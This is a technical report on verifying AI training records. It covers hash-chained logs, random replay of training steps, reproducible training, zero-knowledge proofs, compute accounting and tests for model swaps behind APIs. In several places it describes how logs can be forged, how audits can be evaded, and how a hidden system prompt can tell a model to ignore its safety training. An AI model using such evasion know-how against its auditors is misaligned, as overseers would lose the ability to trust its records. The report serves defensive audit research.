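*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes tests that a developer could run on such a system before relying on it. Testers remove, alter and reorder records, substitute evidence, cut off the end of the log and rebuild the whole chain, and the system has to detect each change. The paper predicts that an outside anchor will be needed only to detect the rebuilt chain, but the reasoning in *BioFirewall* implies that detecting a missing end requires one too.

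### Crashes, clocks and disks

An outsider's copy of the hash can't reveal an event that the software failed to save. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) addresses this problem for AI agents with a gate that blocks each action until the record of the decision behind it is safely stored. A training program could follow the same rule by waiting for the record to be written to disk before every weight update, but the delays would add up.

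A training program can get most of the benefit of waiting for log entries to be written to disk by waiting only when it saves a checkpoint. After a crash, the run resumes from the last checkpoint, so updates made after it don't affect the final model. The program should therefore make sure the log is on disk before marking a checkpoint as complete, and store the log's latest hash with the checkpoint. When the run restarts, the program can check the log against that hash and stop if entries are missing.

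A crash may also leave half a line at the end of the log. The recovery program should move the fragment to a separate file, then log an event with the fragment's hash, the checkpoint used for the restart and the cause of the crash, if known. It should never rewind the log to match the checkpoint, because the abandoned steps are part of what happened and completeness is one of the ALCOA+ attributes. Staff should send the escrow holder only hashes of entries already safely written to disk. Otherwise, a crash could destroy an entry whose hash the holder already has, and the loss would look like tampering.

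Keeping accurate time is harder at isolated sites because the machines can't contact public time servers. The site can run its own time server, perhaps with a satellite receiver, and log every correction. Even when a clock is wrong, the chain preserves the order of events in each file, so the log should include event and step numbers as well as times.

A hash lodged with the escrow holder proves that earlier entries existed by the time it was received. To show that entries are not older than claimed, the auditor can supply a fresh random number for the log. If the number goes into the log at nine on Monday and the escrow holder receives the latest hash at nine on Tuesday, the software must have added the entries between them during those 24 hours, although someone could have drafted their text earlier.

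Write-once storage prevents files from being altered or deleted until a set date. Ojewale and colleagues mention it as one option for an audit trail, and it protects well against clean-up scripts and careless staff. On some systems, an administrator who controls the clock can end the retention period early by moving the clock forward, so the storage needs a clock that local staff can't adjust. A cheaper measure is to mark the log file as append-only in Linux, though anyone with full administrator rights can remove the mark. Neither measure prevents someone from destroying the disk, so it is worth keeping a second copy in another building.

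### Logbooks for changes the software can't record

Some important changes happen outside the training program, such as when a technician restores a machine from a backup, sets its clock by hand or replaces the disk that holds the log. Drug laboratories have a similar problem with older instruments that have no audit trail. The MHRA lets companies use written procedures and logbooks for these instruments if they can show that the controls work. It treats the printout as the original record for simple equipment that stores no electronic data, such as some balances and pH meters.

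These logbooks are controlled documents. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, stamped for official use by a document control group, so that missing pages and unofficial notebooks are easy to spot. A company that uses loose forms can number them, count them when they are returned, and keep the spoiled ones. US manufacturing rules also require a chronological log for major equipment. The person who cleaned or maintained the equipment and the person who double-checked the work must both sign or initial each entry. In the laboratory, a second person must review the original test records for accuracy and completeness.

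A training site could keep a similar book in the machine room. Each entry would give the time, the machine, the change and the reason, along with the log's latest hash and event count before and after the work. Two people would sign each entry. The second signer should watch the work, because a reset clock or a replaced disk may leave nothing to inspect afterwards. An auditor could then compare the book with the electronic log and ask about any restart that appears in only one.

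Paper is slow and hard to search, so it suits a few manual interventions a week but not thousands of automatic setting changes. A second signature helps only if the person signing is willing to object. At Able Laboratories, supervisors took part in the falsification alongside the analysts. The second person should therefore come from outside the training team, or be the resident inspector if the site has one.

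## How can an auditor check that the recorded training took place?

A developer can seal a log that was false from the start. Its software could record a week of training on honest answers while the cluster trained the model on something else. Every hash in the chain would still match, and so would an escrow holder's copies. To check whether the record is true, an auditor has to compare it with the computation it describes, most directly by repeating some of that computation.

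### Re-running a random sample of steps

Every training step is a calculation. It takes the full training state after the previous step and a batch of data, and produces the next full training state. An auditor who has the state, the batch, the code and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the hash in the log. Repeating every step would cost as much as the original run, so the auditor replays a sample that the developer could not predict:

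1. Commit. Before training, the developer hands over hashes of the starting weights, dataset, code and settings. During training, it logs a hash of the state after every step and saves a full training state at regular intervals.
2. Seal. When the run ends, the developer gives the log's final hash to an outsider.
3. Challenge. The auditor draws step numbers at random.
4. Replay. For each chosen step, the developer supplies the last state saved before it and the batches that followed. The auditor checks these against the sealed hashes, re-runs the training up to the chosen step and compares the results.

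The challenge has to come after the seal, because a developer that knew the step numbers in advance could carry out those steps honestly and invent the rest. The developer could also seal several versions of the log and keep the one that resulted in the most convenient step numbers, so the outsider should accept only one seal per run. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes combining the log's final hash with random numbers from a public beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. The paper's prototype drew the numbers on a local machine instead.

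Proof-of-Learning, from 2021, was an early scheme of this kind. As Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *SciCheck*, the developer logged checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-ran parts of the log and compared the results with the checkpoints. Other researchers later showed that forged logs could pass these checks with less work than honest training. Newer schemes are therefore stricter about when the developer must commit to its records, who chooses which parts to re-run, and how closely the results must match the checkpoints.

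### What a sample can catch

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are bad, and the auditor picks s steps at random. The chance of picking at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In an example from Xia and colleagues, the auditor checks 10 steps out of 200. The chance of catching a single bad step is 5%. It rises to 23% if there are five bad steps and 41% if there are ten. For a 90% chance of picking one of five bad steps, the auditor would have to choose 74 of the 200.

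The actual odds are better than these, because the auditor also re-runs the steps between the saved state and the chosen step, but they are still poor for catching a one-off change. If someone alters the weights at step 50 and follows the rules afterwards, steps 51 to 200 will all replay correctly from the altered weights, and only step 50 will fail. Sampling works much better against a developer that skips work throughout a run. If the developer skipped a fifth of the updates, ten checks would have about a 90% chance of catching it.

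Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking suspicious steps more often. Their system ranks steps by how unusual their logged change in loss and weight update size are, then directs most of its checks to the top 15%. The developer could have faked these numbers, so the system uses them only to decide where to look. It also reserves some checks for random steps from the rest of the run, though rounding can reduce that share to zero when there are few checks in total.

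They tested the system on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. In a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion weights, they planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The random challenge selected ten steps. The first seven passed, but the eighth, step 35, failed because the logged update size was zero and the replay produced about 0.085. The audit stopped there, so it never reached step 51, but separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

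Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145. The auditor replayed 34 steps to check eight, because reaching a chosen step meant re-running the steps before it.

Guided sampling saved more work for some types of cheating than for others. On a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, the researchers calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of directly picking a bad step, then timed an audit with that many checks.

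| Bad steps in a 100-step run | Random checks needed | Guided checks needed | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a quadrupled learning rate | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 with a quadrupled learning rate | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 with a skipped update | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so the guided audit made most of its checks where no updates had been skipped. The researchers also knew where the faults were when they calculated these numbers, and a real auditor would not. Training with a changed grader prompt could produce ordinary losses and update sizes, so an alignment auditor has little reason to expect the larger savings.

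### Evidence that needs less re-running

An auditor may be unable to recognise a false log from its statistics alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 2,700 training runs, some of which they had tampered with or fabricated. The verifier trained a reference model, compared its gradient statistics with those of the submitted run, and then re-ran randomly chosen segments. The statistics exposed some strong tampering, but none of the statistical detectors the researchers tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Only re-running segments caught those fabricated runs.

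The models in these tests had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Apertus 70B has about 140,000 times as many as the largest of them. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mainly because of the reference run, which nobody would do for a large language model. The reference run is the easiest part for an auditor to skip, since re-running segments accounted for most of the accuracy against the attacks tested.

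Proof of training data also takes little computation, because the auditor only has to run saved checkpoints on the declared data, without repeating any training. A model tends to be unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *OVIG* how a verifier can treat this as evidence that the model saw the data. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show the expected signs for all the declared data and still have trained on other data. The method can therefore support a claim that a developer used particular data, but it offers little help in showing that the developer did not use other data.

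### Why an honest replay can give a different result

A replay can fail to match even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

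Real machines keep more digits, but training involves very many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other reasons that results can differ between machines. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. Different types of processor can also produce different random numbers from the same seed, and changing the number of machines can change the order in which a model sees its data.

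Many training programs have a "deterministic mode", which gives the same result each time on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from reproducibility, which means that different kinds of hardware produce exactly the same bits. An auditor who can use an identical machine needs only determinism, but one using different hardware needs either reproducibility or a rule for how much difference to accept.

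To calibrate such a rule, Su and colleagues ran the same training steps on ten types of GPU, measured how far the honest results differed, and set the limit at three times that range. They compare gradients rather than weights, because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. On Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion weights, checking added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. Saving the state every 2,000 steps rather than every step cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000.

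Their system caught every shortcut they tried, including dropped data, stale updates and lower-precision arithmetic. Because a tolerance leaves room for a developer to make small deliberate changes, they also tested attacks designed to stay within the limit while altering particular behaviours, and none succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the design assumes that someone calibrates the limit honestly and that most of the checking committee is honest. It also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored values.

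Xia and colleagues required an exact match instead. Using the same type of chip and the same software, they replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. For the 7B models, deterministic training with hashing took 13% to 50% longer than ordinary training, depending on the length of the text. The hashes and saved states accounted for less than one percentage point of that increase. A developer can therefore keep a detailed record with little extra training time, but making the training exactly repeatable for an auditor adds much more.

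### A run that ordinary computers can repeat

Open-1B, released by the company Gensyn in September 2026, has the most reproducible training. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 high-end GPUs. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop or a machine without a GPU, and get exactly the same result, bit for bit.

Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, both within a chip and between machines. Their random-number generator calculates each value directly from the seed and a position, so the value is the same on any machine. The data also arrive in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. On a single computer, the audit program computes each GPU's share of a training step in turn and combines the results in the original order.

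This also made the restarts easier to check. The run had seven segments, each resuming from an earlier checkpoint and repeating some steps. The team could compare hashes for the repeated steps to confirm that the new segment matched the old one. The OPT-175B engineers restarted their run dozens of times and had no comparable check.

The whole run used about three and a half years of computing time on a single high-end GPU, so one auditor could not realistically replay it. Gensyn's solution is to have many people certify a few steps each. It has released the full dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

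The main drawback of reproducible training is that it is slow. It took about five times as long as an optimized version of the same recipe on six machines, and almost seven times as long on one. These figures exclude the time spent hashing the full state, which added about six seconds per step. With hashing included, the published speeds imply that the actual run was about 6.7 times slower than optimized training. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by moving that work to the GPU. Partly because of the expense, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much data as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it does worse on most benchmarks.

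RepOps, the core library that controls the rounding, is proprietary. An auditor who replays Open-1B with RepOps is checking Gensyn's training with Gensyn's own software, so a fault in the library would appear identically in the original run and the replay. Independent software that followed the same rounding rules would provide a stronger check.

### Moving the checks to the developer's machines

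In Liu and Sharma's method, the developer does most of the checking. A program running alongside training takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update, logs hashes of the data, and replays a random 1% of updates. It records the results in a signed certificate, which an auditor can check on one ordinary processor core without seeing how the developer trained the model.

The system computes the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a small set of fixed vectors and hashing the result, which is much faster than hashing every weight. A change that left the fingerprint intact would have to involve many weights at once. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, even attacks designed to evade the fingerprint failed unless they ruined the model. The system worked on models with up to 2 billion weights. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11%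 more memory.

The certificate's most attractive feature for an alignment auditor is that it covers what was not used in training as well as what was. The signed record is unbroken from the first weights to the last, so the auditor can look up a specific text and see whether any recorded batch contained it. This lookup would miss a paraphrase, however, because its hash would be different. The replay checks also cover only a sample of updates. If 1% are checked, there must be about 300 false updates for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

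The low overhead depends on the assumption that the developer can't imitate, extract or modify the program that signs the certificate, even though it runs on machines where the developer controls the training script, the memory and the storage. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to prevent this. Their formal proof of security relies on a stronger cryptographic link between the program and the training, but the fast version replaces that link with the disguise. The disguise may be enough to deter researchers from cheating on a public leaderboard, which is the use Liu and Sharma have in mind. It seems much less safe against an AI company with its own security engineers and months to study the program.

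### Checking without seeing the data or weights

Ordinary replay requires the auditor to handle the developer's weights and training data. For a frontier model, the auditor must move saved states of perhaps 14 terabytes each, as in the earlier storage example, and find enough hardware to rerun training from them. If the auditor borrows the developer's cluster, the developer controls the machines used for the check.

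*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices on the cluster's network that would copy the traffic and commit to a record of it, so the evidence would not come only from the developer's own logging software. A separate site with no outside connection would then re-run random samples of the computation. The design includes cryptographic proofs as a backup, to adopt if they mature enough to become the better choice.

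A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. With such a proof of training, an auditor would not need access to the weights or data. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined a version for training and warned that general-purpose proof systems would be far too slow for it.

The developer first commits to the weights and data. It then rewrites the training step as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them. Random questions keep the proof short. A common technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds of questions, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion terms. A developer that claimed a false sum would almost certainly give a wrong answer in one of the rounds.

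Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is slow. The developer has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using exact arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA step on a 7B model involves allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, a layer at a time. They collected these costs from different systems:

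| What the proof shows | Model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|
| The model processed 2,048 tokens correctly | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes |
| One LoRA step followed the rules | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| A checkpoint reaches a stated score on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The fine-tuning proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the steps themselves. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final check of under 200 milliseconds, but the survey found no model size for these times.

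The computation needed to prove a model's answers may be falling faster than the computation needed to prove its training. One company in the survey, Attestable, reports producing proofs for a 31B model at 53 tokens per second, while earlier systems reached one to three tokens per second on models less than a hundredth of that size.

The proof in the table's last row comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026). The work needed to produce it does not depend on how long the model trained, because it proves only that the committed weights achieve a certain score on chosen text. It would help an auditor check a claim about the result of training, but would not show which data or graders produced the weights.

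In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that the approach could work for the largest models. They observe that rules based on the amount of computing used in training depend on self-reporting, because there is no technical way to verify it. Proving a step takes a thousand times as much computing as training it, so a developer could not prove every step of a frontier run. It could, however, seal the log and prove only a random sample, with the same odds of detection as replay.

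Secure hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it can keep data secret and certify that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. The auditor has to trust the chip maker and the chip's design. Su and colleagues warn that AI workloads in such hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks from the host machine, which is a problem when the company under audit owns that machine.

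To support a claim about the chain of thought, a developer could run just the small program that assembles and sends each grader's input inside protected hardware. The rest of the training would not have to run there. The hardware would sign a hash of every input, and the auditor would read the program to see which parts of the model's output it could include in those inputs.

### How far these methods reach into alignment training

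Open-1B and Training Witnesses cover pretraining, and the other demonstrations on language models cover small fine-tuning jobs. None of them replays a reinforcement learning run. In such a run, the model generates the training data as it trains, and the rewards may depend on tools, people or another company's model.

An auditor could check the attempts, the scores and the weight update of a reinforcement learning step separately. The update is the easiest to check because it is an ordinary calculation once the attempts and scores are on file. Replaying it would show whether the recorded rewards were the ones that changed the model. If a hidden grader had lowered some of the rewards, an update based on the recorded ones would give weights that differ from the model's. A developer could pass the earlier check, which compares the weighted sum of the scores with the logged total, by falsifying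 the total, but that would not be enough to pass a replay of the update.

The attempts are harder to reproduce because a tiny rounding difference can change which token the model samples, and all the text after it may then change. The auditor can instead feed the recorded text to the saved checkpoint and calculate how probable each token was. Text from another source would usually be less probable than text the model had sampled itself. This check must allow for rounding differences, and it would not reveal whether the developer had quietly discarded other attempts.

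Auditors may be unable to reproduce the results a model got from tools during training, such as a search page that has since changed. They can re-run a coding task if the developer kept the container image. If the developer trained the model against a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI now does for some models, auditors can send the same queries to that copy. Otherwise, they have to rely on the recorded response.

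How well an auditor can check a score depends on the grader. A program that runs unit tests should give the same result when rerun. A language model can too, if the developer kept its weights and runs it deterministically. In that case, the developer should log the raw score to full precision as well as the final verdict. Suppose the log lists only the answer as the grader's input, when the grader also received the reasoning. The verdict might be "pass" either way, but the underlying probabilities would almost certainly differ in some decimal place, so rerunning the grader on the logged input would show that the log was false. Comparing verdicts alone is much less likely to reveal this, because of the ordinary disagreement between graders that limited OpenAI's score comparison.

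Cryptographers have also started to work on graders. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a committed reward model produced a given score, without revealing the model. In tests on reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Converting the models to the exact arithmetic the proofs require changed some results, but the converted models agreed with the originals on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between answers.

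At that speed, proving all 2.9 million scores from Apertus 8B's online training stage would take one machine at least four and a half years, so a developer would again have to prove only a random sample. The proof also starts after other software has turned the text into numbers, so it does not establish that the numbers came from the answer alone, which matters for claims about the chain of thought. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not show that the reward model is unbiased or well trained.

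Human graders can't repeat a judgement exactly, and no proof can reconstruct what they thought. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that depend on an outside source, such as a person, an experiment or the web. It proves that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations in the random oracle model, a theoretical setting that treats a hash function as perfectly random. This holds even if the prover and the verifier can work for much longer than the original computation took. But if the outside source signs each of its answers, efficient proofs are possible for all of these computations.

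Developers could start collecting signatures long before such proofs are practical. A data-work platform could sign each comparison together with a hash of what the rater saw. A company that supplies a grading model could sign each score together with the input the model received. The developer would then need the outside party's cooperation to invent a judgement or change the text that went with it. Signatures would also help with ordinary audits, where the auditor otherwise has only the developer's word that a recorded human judgement is real.

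Some reinforcement learning projects already keep records that allow partial checks. *FSPO* (2026) uses hashed receipts to link its reported metrics to the code, settings, execution logs and evaluator records behind them. Its checklist includes replay for the underlying mechanism but only receipts for the trainer.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a more hands-on approach, in which the project's developers reviewed between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 training environments every one to three days. They looked for impossible records, such as a session with two final results, and for commands that read the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the model was giving a constant answer. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the graded work from the log of edits and checked what it did. An outside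 auditor could also run the grader on the rebuilt work and compare the result with the recorded score. This would catch a false score but not a false log of edits.

If the developer provides no logs, an auditor can still look for traces of training in the released weights. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with its base model to test whether particular prompts were used in reinforcement learning. Prompts that the base model already handled well leave only weak traces, because the model had little to learn from them. As with canary strings, the lack of a trace is therefore only weak evidence that the developer left a prompt out.

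## How would an auditor know that nothing was left out or swapped?

An auditor could replay every recorded step of a training run, get an exact match each time, and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model. The developer may not have logged every run. Someone may have changed the weights after the last recorded step. Or the developer may be serving customers a different model from the one the auditor examined.

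Today's tools can expose a break in the sequence of checkpoints and catch many crude swaps of a served model. Small unlogged runs are much harder to rule out, and for those an auditor still has to rely largely on the developer's honesty.

### Runs that nobody logged

An unlogged run can matter even if the released model doesn't descend from it, because a developer can train several versions and report only the best score, like a drug laboratory that repeats a test until a sample passes. If a developer trains 20 equally honest versions of a model and scores each on an honesty test with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be nearly 4 points above the model's true level.

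Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, shows that the common practice of logging only successful runs can leave most trials unrecorded. A language model proposed changes to machine-learning experiments, and a separate program recorded every trial, including crashes. Wong compared this with a loop that saved a record only when a trial ran successfully. On a small language-model training task, all 30 of the loop's trials failed, so its log was empty, just as if nobody had run anything. On a task using bank-marketing data, 13 of 20 failed. In total, 43 of the 50 trials went unrecorded, although nothing in the surviving records was false. Wong chose the two tasks to cover different failure rates and cautions that 43 in 50 is not a typical loss.

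Deliberate omission is just as easy. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) points out that researchers control their own experiment trackers, so they decide what to log and which runs to share, and they can edit a log before sharing it. Publishing a plan in advance commits them to the plan, but doesn't tie the reported numbers to a particular run.

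Keita and Homan address this with a tool that researchers put in front of their usual training command. Whenever a run ends, even in a crash, the tool notifies an outside service. The final signed report shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that runs started without the tool go undetected.

Registering a run before it starts is safer, because a machine that crashes may never send a closing message. Wong's software writes a "pending" file before each trial. If the trial crashes, the file remains, and no new trial can begin until someone has recorded the failure. A developer could build the same rule into its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. No job would get chips until it had a registry entry with a consecutive number, a purpose, a code hash and the hash of its starting checkpoint. If the escrow holder who receives the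 daily log hash also receives the latest run number, nobody can later delete run 212 without leaving a gap between 211 and 213.

### Adding up the computing time

Registration covers only jobs that go through the scheduler. To look for others, an auditor can compare the logged runs with everything the cluster could have done. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The developer accounts for enough of its chips' time to show that too little remains for a forbidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, convert each declared job into chip-hours:

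chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the auditor examines 30 days of use.

| Use | Declared operations | Utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 2.5 million |
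| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.0 million |
| Evaluations and failed runs | 0.72 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 1.0 million |
| Idle time and repairs | | | 0.9 million |
| Accounted for | | | 6.4 million |
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | | | 7.2 million |
| Unexplained | | | 0.8 million |

The auditor can rule out a second pretraining run of the same size, because the unexplained time is too short for one. But alignment training can need far less compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 420 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. More than 1,900 such jobs would fit into the unexplained time.

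The result also depends heavily on the utilisation figures. If the pretraining run achieved 45% instead of 40%, it needed about 280,000 fewer chip-hours, which leaves room for hundreds more small jobs. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have involved 1.5 × 10²⁵. The auditor has to know which figure the developer declared and whether the chips really repeated the calculations.

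An auditor can find small unregistered jobs more easily by matching each job in the scheduler's log to a registry entry. The scheduler records how long each job held each chip, so a 420-chip-hour job missing from the registry would appear as an unmatched row, even though it would be too small to notice in the monthly total. This assumes that the scheduler's log is complete. If the developer rents its cluster, the auditor can check the total independently against the cloud provider's bills.

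A developer that owns its cluster has no such bills, and a power meter is a weak substitute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate from measurements on an NVIDIA A100 chip that a power reading alone could miss hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include re-running the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. On the example cluster, that would still be enough for about 2,500 of the small fine-tuning jobs.

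Scher and Thiergart rated a registry of training records as highly feasible and compute accounting as moderately feasible, and estimated that each would need less than a year of development. They made these estimates in November 2024 for agreements between rival states. An audit of a cooperative company should be easier, so developers could reasonably start both now.

Neither method covers computers the auditor doesn't know about. A few hundred rented chips could finish the small fine-tuning job in an hour or two, and a member of staff may be the auditor's only source of information about such a run. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and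 how loyal those people are.

### A missing step before release

To check that nobody altered the weights between recorded steps, an auditor can compare checkpoint hashes. Each step's record gives the hash of the weights that went in and the hash of the weights that came out. The output of one step should be the input of the next. In this invented example, the hashes are again shortened to four characters:

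| Recorded step | Weights in | Weights out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3fa1 | 90cc |
| Preference training | 90cc | 5e27 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5e27 | d81b |
| Conversion for release | 77f0 | a4e9 |

The released file's hash, a4e9, matches the last record. But reinforcement learning produced d81b, while the conversion started from 77f0, so at least one step is missing from the records. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the team averaging several checkpoints, in which case the record should list all of them as parents.

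Developers often store released weights with fewer bits per number to make the model cheaper to run. This conversion changes the hash even without further training, so it needs a record. The auditor can then repeat the conversion on the logged checkpoint and check whether it produces the released file, which takes far less computing than replaying any training.

An unbroken chain shows that the files fit together, but the description of a step can still be false. A developer could add a week of unrecorded fine-tuning and count it as part of the reinforcement learning. An auditor would need replay to expose this. Nobody has yet demonstrated replay on a frontier reinforcement learning run, so for now auditors must partly trust the developer's account of what happened within a long stage.

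If a developer builds on another company's open model, the auditor may also have no records of the training done before the developer downloaded it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would issue a signed receipt for each job. A verifier could use the receipts to trace weights back to their random starting values and add up the computing used along the way.

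In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) focus on a security threat: an insider or intruder who secretly alters a model, which the developer itself would want to prevent. They think a full audit trail requires a snapshot at every training step, possibly including weights, gradients, random seeds and data batches. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks and call for research into more scalable methods. The mix of frequent hashes and occasional full states described earlier would avoid most of that storage.

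Their proposals for the release itself need much less new technology. More than one person would have to authorise a deployment, and someone independent would check that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. A log would record who approved each deployment, what tests they ran and how the model was supposed to behave. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their security measures slow staff down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

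Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often modify a model after outside evaluators have tested it. If developers won't stop doing this, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a secure audit trail to limit how far the model can change before release. They rate it moderately feasible to prove that the trained, evaluated and deployed models are the same, and estimate that the method would take one to four years to develop. They give partial replay the same rating and estimate one to five years.

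An auditor who can query a model but can't obtain its files can still use the order of a recorded run's training data to look for evidence that the model descends from that run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that models remember recent training examples better than older ones. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each example from the run, then checks whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities. Because developers shuffle their data, an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

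Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong in an unrelated model was on the order of one in 100 million or less. The test still works after further training, so a positive result confirms the parent model but doesn't show that the record of later steps is complete.

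### A different model behind the same name

An auditor can check a served model most directly by hashing the weights on the machines that answer customers and comparing the result with the audited checkpoint's hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. The developer's ordinary software could report the right hash while serving other weights. An on-site inspector could run the check with today's tools. The check has to include every file the server loads, because a small add-on file can change a model's behaviour without changing the main file.

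An auditor who checks only that the weights match could miss a swap. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have different safeguards but identical weights, so both would pass. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats what is being tested as a served instance, which includes the version, numerical precision and decoding settings as well as the model. An alignment auditor should also include the system prompt, the filters and the rules for routing requests to other models. The developer would log a dated hash of each whenever it changed.

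Checking only a model's weights would not reveal a change to its system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

An auditor outside the building can compare a service's answers with those of an audited reference copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the audited weights. For each answer, it calculates how surprising the text is to the audited model:

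z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is −log p for the token at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ under the audited model. If the audited model wrote the answer, z should usually be close to zero. The test adjusts for the provider's apparent randomness setting, then counts the answers with z above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than honest services normally produce.

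The researchers tried this test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting it almost never detected the substitute, an older release, though it detected the same release 69% of the time when a different company served it. All the substitutes were different models or earlier releases. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the audited model would probably be harder to detect.

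A test that tolerates honest differences between providers can also miss changes that matter to an alignment auditor. *API-TAIL*, for example, deliberately allows for default system prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test better suited to finding hidden prompts. This test beat two alternatives at detecting hidden prompts that instructed a model to ignore its safety training, but it could not reliably detect versions of two models stored at 8 bits per number. *API-TAIL* adapted the test and recalibrated it to allow for ordinary differences between providers, and the resulting version never caught the main 10% substitutions in that paper's experiments.

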